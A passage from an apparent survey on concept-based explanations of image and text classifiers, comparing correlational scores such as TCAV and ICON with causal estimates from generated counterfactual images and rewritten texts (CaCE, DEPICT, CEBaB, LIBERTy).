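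The scores did better at ranking classifiers. Goyal and colleagues trained four classifiers on bathroom and shower photos with a pasted object, varying the degree of bias in the training data. The true effects were 0.13, 0.33, 0.60 and 0.69. ConExp was 0.23, 0.49, 0.79 and 0.84, and TCAV was 0.72, 0.94, 0.99 and 1.00. Both scores ranked the classifiers correctly, but this is weak evidence for them because the true effect grew with the bias in the training data, so any measure of that bias would have given much the same order. On coloured digits, ConExp was between 1.6 and 2.1 times the true effect.

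### Is TCAV purely correlational?

Goyal and colleagues describe TCAV as "purely relying on correlations", while Kim and colleagues class it among the methods that perturb an input and observe the result. Each description fits one part of the procedure. The derivative gives the effect of a tiny intervention on the activations, instead of on the photos, with the rest of the network left alone. The analyst relies on correlations to learn the direction and name it. In the two-activation example, a step along (0.62, 0.78) raises the "bicycle" score in every photo, but the analyst is wrong to call that direction "car".

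So "purely" is too strong, but the criticism matters in practice because readers of an explanation rely on the name. It also follows that an analyst can reduce the confounding by choosing better examples of the concept, even if the training data were biased. That may be why TCAV did well in the caption experiment, where Kim and colleagues learned the caption direction from images in which they had shuffled all the other pixels.

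In *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024) relate TCAV to correlation mathematically. At the last layer before the output, the class score is a sum of the activations weighted by w, so its derivative along the concept direction v is w · v for every photo. The usual TCAV score at this layer can therefore only be 0 or 1. They average the derivatives instead of counting signs, which gives w · v itself. They then prove that, under certain conditions, this value is close to the average strength of the concept among the photos that the model assigns to the class, which can be computed without any intervention.

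The theorem by Feng and colleagues has very restrictive conditions. They scale all activations to length 1 and measure a photo's concept strength as a · v. If a is almost parallel to w for every photo in the class, a · v must be almost equal to w · v. To guarantee a difference below 0.1, the theorem requires a threshold so strict that every photo assigned to the class lies within about 3 degrees of w. Photos of zebras presumably vary much more than that in most networks. The theorem identifies a case in which sensitivity and correlation agree, but it doesn't show that they agree in general.

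### What concept vectors learn

Analysts often check a concept vector by measuring how accurately its linear classifier recognises the concept in new photos. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, show that this check can be misleading. They trained a classifier for "horse" on the activations of a widely used image network, then collected photos that it wrongly labelled as horses. They trained a second classifier to recognise those photos, using no photos of horses. They did the same for 148 concepts.

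The ordinary classifiers recognised their concepts with an average accuracy of 81%, and the classifiers trained without the concept reached 74%. Guessing would give 50%. The two kinds of direction were similar, with an average cosine of 0.62 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). For comparison, the cosine between the directions for "sink" and "toilet" was 0.44. Synthetic images that strongly activated the "car" direction contained vegetation and pieces of road.

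The accuracy figures are good evidence that a classifier can do well by recognising a concept's surroundings. The cosine is less informative, because the researchers used the first classifier to select the misleading photos, and this makes the second direction resemble the first. Some of the photos may also have shown things that look like the concept, such as cows for "horse", and not just its usual surroundings.

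Concept vectors can still be informative. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues computed TCAV scores for the concept "dog" on all 1,000 of the network's classes, more than 100 of which are dog breeds. A step towards "dog" raised the network's scores for dog breeds about 70% of the time, and its scores for most other classes about 50%. But the result depended on the layer, and several late layers showed no clear rise for dog breeds.

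### Repairs to the vectors

One repair is to replace the linear classifier with the difference between average activations, as in the two-activation example. *Probing the Probes* and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) both credit this method to Pahde and colleagues, who found it more robust to noise. However, this method doesn't remove confounding. The reproducibility study warns that the difference in averages will mix a concept with whatever determines the class if the two are correlated.

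The study addresses this by taking all the examples from one class. If our analyst uses only photos of bicycles, those with cars average (1, 1) and those without average (1, 0). The difference is (0, 1), a pure "car" direction, so a step along it leaves the "bicycle" score unchanged. However, only 10 of her 100 bicycle photos lack a car, and those 10 may also differ in other ways, such as by showing forest paths.

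In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) adjust existing concept vectors with a penalty that pushes the directions of different concepts closer to perpendicular. They report that inserting or removing one concept then affects correlated concepts less. Separating the vectors makes sense if their overlap comes from the example photos, but the network may also use shared features for related concepts, in which case forcing the vectors apart would distort the explanation. Kim and colleagues consider it natural that "brown hair" and "black hair" have overlapping vectors.

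Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues instead use outlines of objects to train the vector to respond to the object rather than the background. They also sum each feature over all positions in the photo, so the vector can't depend on where something appears. This helped with "building", for which many vectors had responded to the upper corners of photos, possibly as a sign of sky. It also brought the TCAV scores of "dog" for unrelated classes closer to 0.5. But it can't help with concepts that have no outline, such as "night".

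### Scoring many concepts together

Rane and colleagues argue that these repairs don't fix the underlying mistake, which is testing each concept separately. Their method, ICON, measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept accounts for when all the listed concepts and the correct answer are considered together. If two concepts overlap, ICON assigns the shared part to the one with the stronger link to the activations.

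In the bicycle example, "car" on its own accounts for 64% of the variance in the "bicycle" score (the square of the 0.8 correlation). But "bicycle" accounts for all of it, so if "bicycle" is on the list, all the variance is attributed to "bicycle" and none to "car".

To test this, Rane and colleagues trained a skin-cancer classifier on photos without a microscope artifact. They then pasted the artifact into the photos used for the explanation, mostly or entirely on melanomas, so that its correlation with melanoma ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. For each method, they scaled the scores of 18 concepts and diagnoses to add up to 100%. The artifact's share under ICON was less than 1% in the last two layers. Its share was up to 12% under a method that measures how well a linear classifier can detect the artifact, and this share rose with the correlation. TCAV scores stayed high and fluctuated. For a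 timestamp that was also absent from training, the usual TCAV score varied between 0.5% and 11% across similar sets of photos.

An equal split among 18 items would give each 5.6%, so 11% is high but not extreme. Rane and colleagues assume the artifact's true importance is zero because the classifier never saw it in training. But a network can respond to a pattern it has never seen, as happens with grey patches, so some of what they count as false alarms may be real sensitivity. They could have checked by comparing the clean classifier's predictions on the same photos with and without the artifact.

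An experiment with brain scans supports this more directly. A network predicted people's age from the scans. The linear-classifier method ranked employment status as the most important concept after age, while ICON gave it practically no importance. In a statistical test that controlled for age and seven other concepts, employment status had no significant link to the predictions. The linear-classifier method probably ranked it so highly because retired people tend to be older, so anything that reveals age also reveals employment status.

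ICON still involves no intervention. By convention, it credits the stronger of two correlated concepts, but the network may be using the weaker one. It also can't credit a confounder that isn't on the list, so if we listed only "car" in the bicycle example, "car" would get 64%. The other 36% would be unexplained, which is at least a sign that something may be missing. Rane and colleagues recommend confirming ICON's findings with targeted tests, and they consider it an open question when its results have a causal interpretation.

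### The same network explained with different photos

The choice of photos can affect the explanation even when the network stays the same. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) explained one classifier of scenes such as "bedroom" and "cornfield" using two collections of photos with labelled objects ("probe datasets"), ADE20k and Pascal.

The researchers first fitted a simple formula that predicts the classifier's output from the objects labelled in two photo collections, ADE20k and Pascal. With ADE20k, the leading concepts for "hockey arena" were grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard. With Pascal, they were plaything and road. The leading concepts for "cornfield" with Pascal were tyre, sky, dog, water and signboard. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal photos but only 0.5% of those in ADE20k. The researchers also labelled 123 units of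 the network by the concepts that activate them, and about half got very different labels from the two collections. One unit was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

The two collections also produced different concept vectors. Across 32 reasonably common concepts, the cosine between a concept's two vectors averaged below 0.1. Two random directions in this layer, which has 512 activations, typically have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero, so the two vectors for "rock", with a cosine of −0.02, were as unrelated as random ones. Yet each set of vectors detected its concepts well within its own collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues didn't compare the resulting TCAV scores, so it is unclear how much the final explanations would have differed.

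Some dependence on the photos is legitimate, because a causal effect also varies with the population. But a causal effect changes only if the classifier responds differently to the altered photos, whereas a formula fitted to labels can change just because dogs and fields appear together more often in one collection than in another.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe dataset that resembles the training data. They estimated the resemblance by retraining the classifier's last layer to reproduce its original predictions on the probe photos. The retrained classifier's predictions matched the originals for 75.7% of ADE20k photos and 63.7% of Pascal photos. A probe dataset that closely resembles the training data makes an explanation more relevant to the photos the classifier was built for, but it doesn't remove confounding. If cars and bicycles tend to appear together in the training photos,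 they will also tend to appear together in a well-matched probe dataset.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining a "bathroom" prediction by the concept "bathtub" suggests that the network detects the bathtub and uses it to predict "bathroom". Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether such concepts are easier for networks to recognise than the classes. They trained linear classifiers for the concepts on a network's activations and measured performance with normalised average precision, which rewards ranking the right photos first and corrects for how rare each concept is. The concepts scored lower, with a median of 7.6% compared with 37.5% for the scene classes. For a collection of bird photos, the medians were 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

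Ramaswamy and colleagues also looked at the five leading concepts in the explanation of each of ten scenes. Every scene had at least one concept that was harder to recognise than the scene itself. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, and all its concepts scored lower: toilet 39.9%, shower 18.8%, countertop 12.6%, bathtub 11.1% and screen door 9.6%. They suggest that methods which highlight such concepts sometimes capture correlations instead of causes, and they advise using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class.

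The comparison favours the classes, because the scene classifier was trained specifically to recognise scenes, while each concept got only a linear classifier on top of an existing network. A network might also use a bathtub's white curved edge without recognising bathtubs reliably. Low learnability is therefore a reason to doubt an explanation, but it doesn't prove that the concept has no effect. Removing the bathtub from the photo and running the classifier again would test this more directly.

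## Estimating causal effects with altered images

Adjustment works well when there is only one confounder and someone has labelled it. With several, an analyst who wants to know how cars affect a "bicycle" score has to sort her photos into groups that share the same value of every confounder, compare photos with and without cars inside each group, and average the differences:

effect = Σ P(group) × (average score with a car − average score without a car)

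Natural photos have many confounders, such as the street, the time of day, the weather and the photographer's habits. Twenty yes-or-no confounders would divide the photos into about a million groups. Most groups would contain no photos, or only photos with cars, leaving nothing to compare. The analyst also could not adjust for any confounder that nobody had labelled.

For these reasons, Goyal and colleagues alter the images instead. The analyst then doesn't need a list of confounders, as long as her alteration changes none of them.

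### Pasting an object into a scene

When researchers build the images themselves, they can alter them exactly and so know the true effect. Goyal and colleagues did this by pasting a cut-out object, such as a dog, into photos of bathrooms and showers. They trained several classifiers to tell bathrooms from showers, varying how often the object appeared in each class. They chose these classes because they are easy to confuse. When the classes were easy to tell apart, the classifiers learned to ignore the object, so its true effect was zero. The experiment therefore covers classifiers trained on a task where a shortcut could help.

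This kind of pasting doesn't work for concepts such as old age or blonde hair, so for these Goyal and colleagues train a second network to produce the altered images.

### A network that makes both versions

The second network is a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder takes an image, its class label and its concept label, and compresses the image into a short list of numbers, the code. Its decoder produces an image from a code and the two labels. Training rewards the pair for reproducing the original image. It also pushes the codes towards a fixed probability distribution, so that a code drawn from that distribution will decode into a believable image. Since the decoder receives the labels separately, the code doesn't need to repeat them, and ideally it describes everything else about the image.

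Goyal and colleagues use this network in two ways. Dec-CaCE uses only the decoder:

1. Choose a class, such as "bathroom", and draw a random code.
2. Decode it twice, with the concept label set to "present" and then to "absent".
3. Run the classifier on both images and subtract the second score from the first.
4. Repeat with many random codes and average the differences.

EncDec-CaCE starts from real photos and uses both halves:

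1. Encode a real photo together with its labels.
2. Decode the code with the concept label flipped.
3. Run the classifier on the real photo and on the decoded image, and subtract the score without the concept from the score with it.
4. Average over all the photos of interest.

EncDec-CaCE can explain a classifier's prediction for one photo or its predictions for a chosen set, such as all the photos it gets wrong. Dec-CaCE can't do this because it generates both of the images it compares. In one example, a classifier was trained to predict gender on photos in which 95% of the women and 5% of the men wore glasses. It gave a photo of someone with glasses a "woman" score of 0.88 and the decoded version without glasses a score of 0.40, so the glasses had an effect of 0.48 on that photo's score.

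Goyal and colleagues warn that the network can be confounded too. If bicycles and cars usually appear together in its training photos, it may add cars when the researchers request bicycles. They expect the method to reduce confounding but not eliminate it.

### Bathrooms and showers

The pasted objects provide a true effect to compare with the estimates. The table gives the effect on the "bathroom" score:

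| Bathrooms with the object | Showers with the object | True effect | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.130 | 0.154 | 0.078 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.328 | 0.310 | 0.291 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.604 | 0.543 | 0.262 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.694 | 0.651 | 0.345 |

Dec-CaCE is within about 0.06 of the true effect in every row. EncDec-CaCE is reasonably close in the second row, but its estimates in the other three are only 43% to 60% of the true effect.

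Goyal and colleagues don't explain the shortfall, but it has at least two plausible causes. If the encoder records the dog in the code, the decoder may draw the dog again even when the label is set to absent, and the score will hardly change. The network may also be able to alter photos in only one direction. For example, if it can add a dog but can't remove one, the photos that already contain a dog contribute nothing to the estimate, which then misses half the effect.

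The other possible cause is that EncDec-CaCE compares a real photo with a generated image, so the difference in score also includes the effect of anything else the network changed in the picture. Suppose a useless network returned the same grey image, with score s, for every photo. A photo with the object would contribute its score minus s, and a photo without it would contribute s minus its score. If half the photos contain the object, s cancels out and the estimate is exactly half the conditional difference. In the last row, the conditional difference is 0.841, so the useless network would give 0.42, which is closer to the truth than the trained network's 0.345.

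Dec-CaCE avoids the second problem because it compares two generated images, which are presumably blurred to a similar degree. A simple fix for EncDec-CaCE would be to decode each code twice, once with the original label and once with the flipped label, and compare the results. *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers* (2020), which uses a similar pair of networks to test classifiers for unfairness, compares altered images with reconstructions in this way. This fix wouldn't help if the code still contained information about the dog.

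### Coloured digits

Handwritten digits are much easier to alter. Goyal and colleagues gave each digit a typical colour and varied how closely individual images matched it. The classifier had to recognise the digit, and the concept was the colour, assigned to the nearest of 13. They measured an effect as the average absolute change in the probabilities of the ten classes.

With the strongest link between digit and colour, the true effect was 0.094, while Dec-CaCE estimated 0.097 and EncDec-CaCE estimated 0.099. With the weakest link, the true effect was 0.058 and the estimates were 0.061 and 0.062, respectively. Across all seven versions of the dataset, both methods overestimated the effect, by at most 0.005.

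The quality of the second network still affected the estimates. Goyal and colleagues also got fairly good estimates with a simpler encoder, but those from the better one were 8% to 49% closer to the truth. Simple images don't guarantee accurate estimates. On the coloured bars, which are simpler than digits, EncDec-CaCE gave 0.30 when the true effect was 0.58, and 0.04 when it was 0.39.

### Blonde hair

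Goyal and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish men from women in CelebA, using photos selected so that blonde hair was more common among the women. The exact causal effect of hair colour is not known for photos of faces, so they used StarGAN, an existing program that can realistically change hair colour in a photo, as a reference.

| Blonde women | Blonde men | StarGAN reference | Dec-CaCE | EncDec-CaCE |
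|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.049 | 0.057 | 0.050 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.176 | 0.209 | 0.174 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.448 | 0.537 | 0.440 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.468 | 0.479 | 0.474 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.523 | 0.585 | 0.513 |

EncDec-CaCE now matches the reference to within 0.01 in every row, while Dec-CaCE is always higher. But Goyal and colleagues calculate the reference in the same way as EncDec-CaCE, by changing the hair in a real photo and comparing the new image's score with the original's. Both calculations therefore use the same score for the real photo, so their close match doesn't show that EncDec-CaCE is the better method for faces. If half the photos showed blonde hair, the two results would be identical even if each calculation used a network that returned only grey images.

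The two networks are better than that, since a grey image would have given 0.38 in the last row. But they could still share a subtler error. If blonde women in CelebA tend to wear more makeup, both networks may have learned to add makeup along with blonde hair, and both estimates would include its effect. Agreement between the two estimates is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than agreement with a known effect.

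### What these experiments leave untested

In the scenes and the digits, the only confounder is the class. Bathrooms contain the object more often than showers do, but Goyal and colleagues presumably chose at random which photos within each class to paste it into. Their network receives the class as a label, so the confounder is one of its inputs.

Ordinary adjustment would also work under these conditions. An analyst could compare bathrooms with and without the object, do the same for showers, and average the two differences. She wouldn't need a generator, though at 99% and 1% she would need many photos, since only one bathroom in a hundred lacks the object. Goyal and colleagues compare their estimates with the unadjusted difference and with TCAV, but not with an adjusted difference. The results therefore show that a generator can recover a known effect, but not that it can handle unlabelled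 confounders, which was the reason for using one. The face images probably do contain unlabelled confounders, but the true effect is unknown for those images.

### Two checks on the generator

Goyal and colleagues propose two checks for cases where the true effect is unknown, and try them on the coloured digits. In the first, they treat the class label as the concept. Changing a 3 into a 7 should have a large effect on any competent digit classifier. The largest possible effect is 0.2, because if the classifier moves from complete certainty about one digit to complete certainty about another, two of the ten probabilities change by 1 and the other eight stay at 0. The network's average effect was 0.152.

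The second check uses a meaningless concept assigned at random to half the images. This concept is unrelated to the digit, so its effect should be zero, and the estimate was 0.003.

They say that failing a check would suggest a substantial error, but that passing doesn't show an estimate to be correct. I think passing shows even less than this suggests, because neither check tests for confounding. The classifiers for coloured digits rely partly on colour. If we change a 3 into a 7 but keep the colour of the 3, their predictions should remain somewhat uncertain, so even a perfect generator may fall short of 0.2. A confounded generator that also switched to the typical colour of a 7 would get closer to 0.2, and so would appear to do better on this check.

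Testing with the meaningless concept has the opposite weakness. Because that concept isn't correlated with anything, the test can't show whether the network mixes up correlated concepts. A network that always adds cars along with bicycles could still pass.

A more informative check would use a concept that is correlated with the class in the photos but that the classifier is known to ignore. One could train the classifier on balanced photos and the generator on unbalanced ones. The experiment with coloured bars came close to this when 60% of the horizontal bars and 40% of the vertical ones were red. The classifier ignored colour, and Dec-CaCE and EncDec-CaCE estimated its effect as 0.02 and 0.00. These estimates are encouraging, but the correlation between colour and class was only 0.2.

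### Diffusion models and single images

Image generators have improved a lot since these experiments. Most recent work uses diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To edit a photo, a program adds enough noise to wipe out some of the detail, then removes the noise in small steps while steering towards the requested change. At each step, the model predicts the noise with the request and without it, and a common technique called guidance exaggerates the difference:

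guided prediction = (1 + w) × prediction with the request − w × prediction without it

A larger w makes the requested change stronger.

Many of these methods explain only single images. Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, add a layer of named concepts, such as "smiling", to the diffusion model. A user flips a concept, and the program edits only the parts of the photo that matter most for it. When the researchers added smiles to faces, a separate classifier detected the smile in 97.9% of the edited photos. An older method reached 99.8%, but it changed more of the photo and often gave people glowing teeth. An analyst could estimate a global effect by running another classifier on many pairs of original and edited photos and averaging the differences in score, but Oueslati and colleagues don't do this.

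Other methods have no named concept to average over. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) uses a saliency map to find the region that matters for the current prediction, then alters it until the prediction changes. In one example, a cat would have been classified as Persian if its fur had been longer and fluffier. People supplied the description "longer and fluffier" after looking at the edited image. The next cat may need a different change, so there is no single concept whose effect we could report for the whole class.

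Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to using generators because this explains one black box with another. If an edited scan changes the prediction, we may not be able to tell whether the change reflects the classifier or an artefact of the generator. Their method works without a generator. For a brain scan that a classifier labels healthy, it finds the most similar scan labelled as a tumour and identifies the pixels that were enough for that label. It then gradually shifts the pixels in a small patch of the healthy scan towards those values until the label changes. If this fails, it tries a bigger patch.

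The test used 560 brain scans and 277 photos of skin lesions. On the brain scans, 85% of the attempts succeeded while staying within a strict limit on visible change. An older method based on a generative adversarial network (a generator trained to fool a second network that detects fakes) also changed most of the predictions, but its images were far from the originals and looked much like one another. This supports the objection, since the generator seems to have learned one standard picture of disease and applied it to every image.

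However, avoiding a generator means giving up realistic concepts. Kelly and colleagues say their patches don't have to look like real disease, since they want to find out what the classifier labels as a tumour. That is a reasonable way to investigate one decision, but it doesn't measure the effect of a concept that a doctor could name.

### Shuffling concepts across a dataset

*DEPICT* (Jabbour, Kondas and colleagues, 2024) uses diffusion to explain a classifier's predictions across a whole dataset. It adapts permutation importance, a standard technique for tabular data that measures how much a model relies on a column by shuffling the column's values among the rows and seeing how much worse the model performs. Shuffling the pixels of chairs among photos would make no sense, so *DEPICT* shuffles the word "chair" among captions instead.

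One method starts with captions that list the contents of each photo, such as "2 person, 1 couch", and uses a diffusion model to generate an image from each caption. It measures the classifier's performance on these images, shuffles one concept among the captions, generates new images and measures again. The concept's importance is the fall in performance, averaged over many shuffles. The performance measure is AUROC, the chance that the classifier scores a random positive image above a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.

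Importance measured by the fall in performance after shuffling a concept differs from the causal concept effect. Suppose a television raises the "home" score by 0.3, and televisions appear in half of the dataset's images, independently of everything else. Shuffling the televisions among the images leaves the dataset as a whole unchanged, so the classifier performs as well as before and the importance is about zero, even though the causal concept effect is 0.3. A fall in performance also doesn't show whether the concept raises or lowers the score.

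Jabbour and colleagues checked their rankings on classifiers whose true weights they knew. The table shows the correlation between estimated and true importance. The last column gives the better result from two common local methods, LIME and Grad-CAM. They turned each method's output into a ranking by measuring how much the highlighted regions overlapped with each object.

| Classifiers | Shuffled captions | Best local method |
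|---|---|---|
| 100 classifiers of coloured shapes | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 15 classifiers of homes and hotels, each trained to rely on one object | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| 6 classifiers of ordinary scenes | 0.35 | 0.27 |

The last row is the most realistic test, but its result is the least convincing. Its 95% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.66, and the generated images were good enough for only three of the six classifiers. All the classifiers in the table were built to detect a fixed list of concepts and add up the results. This is how the researchers knew the true weights, but it means the classifiers had no direct way to use anything off the list. An ordinary network could respond to the lighting or the carpet, which the diffusion model might also change.

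Jabbour and colleagues also studied three classifiers of pneumonia in chest X-rays, one trained to rely on the patient's body mass index, one on age and one on sex. Shuffling the relevant concept lowered AUROC from 0.97 to 0.70 for body mass index, from 0.85 to 0.59 for age and from 1.00 to 0.53 for sex. But the new X-rays also differed in other ways, such as how opaque the lungs looked, and they caution that this may account for part of the fall.

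The methods differ in what they report and how much they cover:

| Method | What changes | What it reports | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dec-CaCE | A named concept | Average change in score | Class or dataset |
| EncDec-CaCE | A named concept | Change in score | One photo, or an average over many |
| Jabbour and colleagues | A named concept, shuffled among captions | Fall in performance | Dataset |
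| Russo and colleagues | A concept removed from a photo that has it | Change in score | One photo, then pooled |
| Oueslati and colleagues | A named concept | An edited image | One photo |
| Luu and colleagues | An important region | An edited image with a new prediction | One photo |
| Kelly and colleagues | A small patch of pixels | An edited image with a new prediction | One photo |

Russo and colleagues remove concepts but never add them, so their pooled summary describes only photos that originally contained the concept. Adding a car to a forest path might have a different effect from removing one from a street.

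### When realistic images bring confounding back

A generator learns what real photos look like, including which concepts tend to appear together. This makes its images believable, but estimating a concept's causal effect requires changing that concept without changing the others that usually appear with it.

In the clearest example, Oueslati and colleagues tried to add beards to women, a combination that is very rare in CelebA. A separate classifier detected a beard in only 1.3% of the photos edited with their model, compared with 74.8% for the older method. They present this as a strength, because their model preserves the correlations in the data and the older method produced unnatural faces.

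A generator that leaves some images almost unchanged can seriously distort the estimate of a causal effect. Suppose a beard lowers a classifier's "woman" score by 0.5 on any face, and half the faces in the dataset are women. If the generator adds beards to the men but returns the women almost unchanged, the estimate will be about 0.25, and the result won't show that half of the interventions failed. The older method has a different problem, because the classifier may react to the unnatural patches as well as to the beard.

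A generator can also change too much. When Oueslati and colleagues set "male" to present, their model removed makeup. It kept long hair, because CelebA contains some men with long hair. An analyst using these images would find that "male" affects a classifier that responds only to makeup. The generator introduces the correlation between "male" and makeup into the estimate, as a fill-in model would if it painted a bicycle where a car had been.

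The total effect of being male should include a lack of makeup only to the extent that being male causes it. A correlation has no direction, so the same generator might also make a face more masculine when used only to remove makeup. Parafita and Vitria (2019), in *Explaining Visual Models by Causal Attribution*, point out more generally that a generator trained on ordinary data doesn't account for what an intervention would cause. They first apply the intervention to a causal model of the concepts and then generate images from the result. Their explanations are local because they average over several altered versions of one photo.

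Guidance can make the problem worse. If a diffusion model associates a disease with one sex, guidance that exaggerates the signs of the disease may also exaggerate the signs of that sex. *Factored Classifier-Free Guidance* (2025) reports that changing a medical finding in chest X-rays with ordinary guidance also shifted the patient's apparent race and sex. The paper's form of guidance reduced these side effects and changed the finding about as well or better.

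Another remedy is to allow changes only inside a marked region. *RadEdit* (2023) does this for medical images and also marks regions that must stay the same, because the editing model would otherwise change things that usually accompany the disease. According to the paper, such masks will probably remain necessary even as editing improves. However, someone has to draw them. When a program predicted where a collapsed lung was, it often marked the chest drain as well as the lung, or only the drain. Doctors use these drains to treat collapsed lungs, so the mask allowed edits to a confounder. Masks also can't isolate a concept such as age, which affects the whole face.

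An analyst can at least check what else changed. Jabbour and colleagues run separate classifiers on the images before and after shuffling to confirm that only the chosen concept changed, which is how they noticed the changes in the lungs. This seems a better check than the two that Goyal and colleagues propose, because it tests directly for the side effects that cause confounding. But it covers only concepts for which the analyst has labels and a reliable detector. Analysts alter images because nobody can list every confounder, yet they need much the same list to check that the generator didn't change any of them.

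## Testing explanations against known causal effects in text

An analyst who alters real photos rarely knows how far her estimate is from the true effect. For text classifiers, researchers have addressed this problem by collecting pairs of texts that differ in one concept. The difference between a classifier's predictions on the two texts is the effect of that concept. We can then check how closely an explanation method, given only the first text, predicts that effect.

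### How to grade an explanation

Suppose a classifier labels restaurant reviews as negative, neutral or positive, and gives one review the scores 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. When the review is rewritten so that the waiter is friendly instead of rude, the scores become 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. The true changes are −0.4, −0.1 and +0.5. The explanation method has to predict these changes from the original review alone.

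Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, compare the predicted changes with the true ones in three ways. Cosine distance measures whether the two lists of changes point in the same direction. L2 distance is the straight-line distance between them. The norm difference compares only their overall size. *LIBERTy* averages the three into a single error distance, where 0 is perfect:

| The explanation predicts | Cosine distance | L2 distance | Norm difference | Average |
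|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes half as large as the true ones | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Changes of the right size in the opposite direction | 2 | 1.30 | 0 | 1.10 |

The average combines quantities with different ranges, so we can't read an error of 0.34 as 34 points of probability. The average is useful mainly for comparing methods on the same texts.

### Restaurant reviews rewritten by people

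For *CEBaB*, crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 reviews from OpenTable, a restaurant-booking website. Each edit changed what a review said about the food, service, ambiance or noise, and the crowdworkers tried to leave everything else alone. Each concept could be positive, negative or, if the review didn't mention it, unknown. Together, the original and rewritten reviews make up 15,089 texts. Five other crowdworkers checked each edit, and in 99% of cases the majority agreed that it had achieved its goal. Crowdworkers also rated every text from one to five stars.

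These ratings let us compare a concept's effect on human readers with its effect on a classifier. The table shows the average change in stars when a concept goes from negative to positive. The classifier is BERT, a language model that Abraham and colleagues trained further to predict the stars:

| Concept | Change in readers' ratings | Change in the classifier's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
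| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues consider the two columns well aligned, and the classifier matches readers on food and noise. But service affects its ratings 45% more than theirs, so an explanation of this classifier should report its own service effect of 1.42 rather than the readers' 0.98.

They tested six explanation methods, including TCAV and the conditional difference, against a simple baseline. To estimate the effect of better service on one review, the baseline predicts the review's four concept values and picks another real review with the same values except that its service is good. It then subtracts the classifier's scores for the first review from those for the second. This baseline did best overall, and only two methods equalled it on any of the three distances. One erases the concept from the network's activations,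 and the other, S-Learner, fits a simple formula from the concept values to the classifier's output.

The comparison somewhat favored the baseline and S-Learner, which were given the change to predict and predicted values for all four concepts. TCAV received neither, so it had to give the same answer whether the service became good or went unmentioned. It also returns a slope instead of a change in score. As tested, these methods don't recover individual effects, but some might do better with the same information as the baseline.

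### Generated and matched texts

A year later, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, tried two substitutes for the missing second text. The first is a text written by a large language model, using a prompt that names the concept to change and lists the confounders that must stay the same.

The second way is matching, which searches a fixed set of real texts for one that has the new concept value and otherwise resembles the original. The 2022 baseline is a simple form of matching. Gat and colleagues also trained an encoder, a network that turns each text into a vector, so that texts with similar vectors make good matches. The encoder learned to place a review close to its ChatGPT-written counterfactuals and far from versions in which the wrong concept had changed. Matching can be up to 1,000 times faster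 than generating a new text for each explanation.

The table gives their average errors on the restaurant reviews, across five classifiers and the same three distances. The last column averages the estimates from ten substitute texts:

| Substitute for the missing text | One text | Ten texts |
|---|---|---|
| Written by T5, a small model trained on the crowdworkers' edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Written by ChatGPT, with a few examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
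| Written by ChatGPT, without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Matched by the specially trained encoder | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Matched on predicted concepts (the 2022 baseline) | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Matched by an encoder trained to predict the stars | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Chosen at random from reviews with the new concept value | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Generated texts were clearly the best. As the bottom row shows, the baseline that beat nearly every established method in 2022 is only slightly better than a random review with the required concept value.

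Gat and colleagues repeated the comparison on tweets that GPT-4 had rewritten to suggest a writer of a certain age, gender or job. Generated texts again performed best. But GPT-4 had also written the reference texts, and they acknowledge that this matters when interpreting the result.

### Ranking concepts by their true effects

People often use an explanation to find out which of two concepts matters more, which does not require knowing the exact effects. For example, an employer checking a hiring model needs to know whether gender matters more than experience. Gat and colleagues propose order-faithfulness as a minimum condition for explanation methods. A method should rank one concept change above another if and only if the first has the larger true causal effect.

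They prove that no method relying only on observed data can always meet this condition. Two processes can produce identical data even though a hidden confounder makes the order of two causal effects differ between them. Such a method gives the same ranking for both processes, so it must be wrong about one of them.

They also prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful. The proof assumes that the substitute texts get the same average prediction as the true counterfactuals. That assumption fails if a language model makes unsuitable edits, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that generated texts work in practice.

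*LIBERTy* turns the condition into a score. For each class, we subtract the true effect of one concept change on a text from the true effect of another, then do the same with the explanation's estimates. The score is the share of classes in which the two differences have the same sign, averaged over texts and pairs of changes. A perfect method scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5 if there are no ties.

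### Texts generated from known equations

In the restaurant reviews, the reference for each effect is a crowdworker's idea of how the review would have read. *LIBERTy*, published in January 2026, replaces this with a structural causal model whose equations are all known. It has three datasets, with texts of about 310 to 350 words on average:

| Dataset | Text | What the classifier predicts | Concepts | Pairs |
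|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | A nurse's interview with a personnel officer | No violence, verbal or physical | Gender, race, age and four facts about the job | 1,317 |
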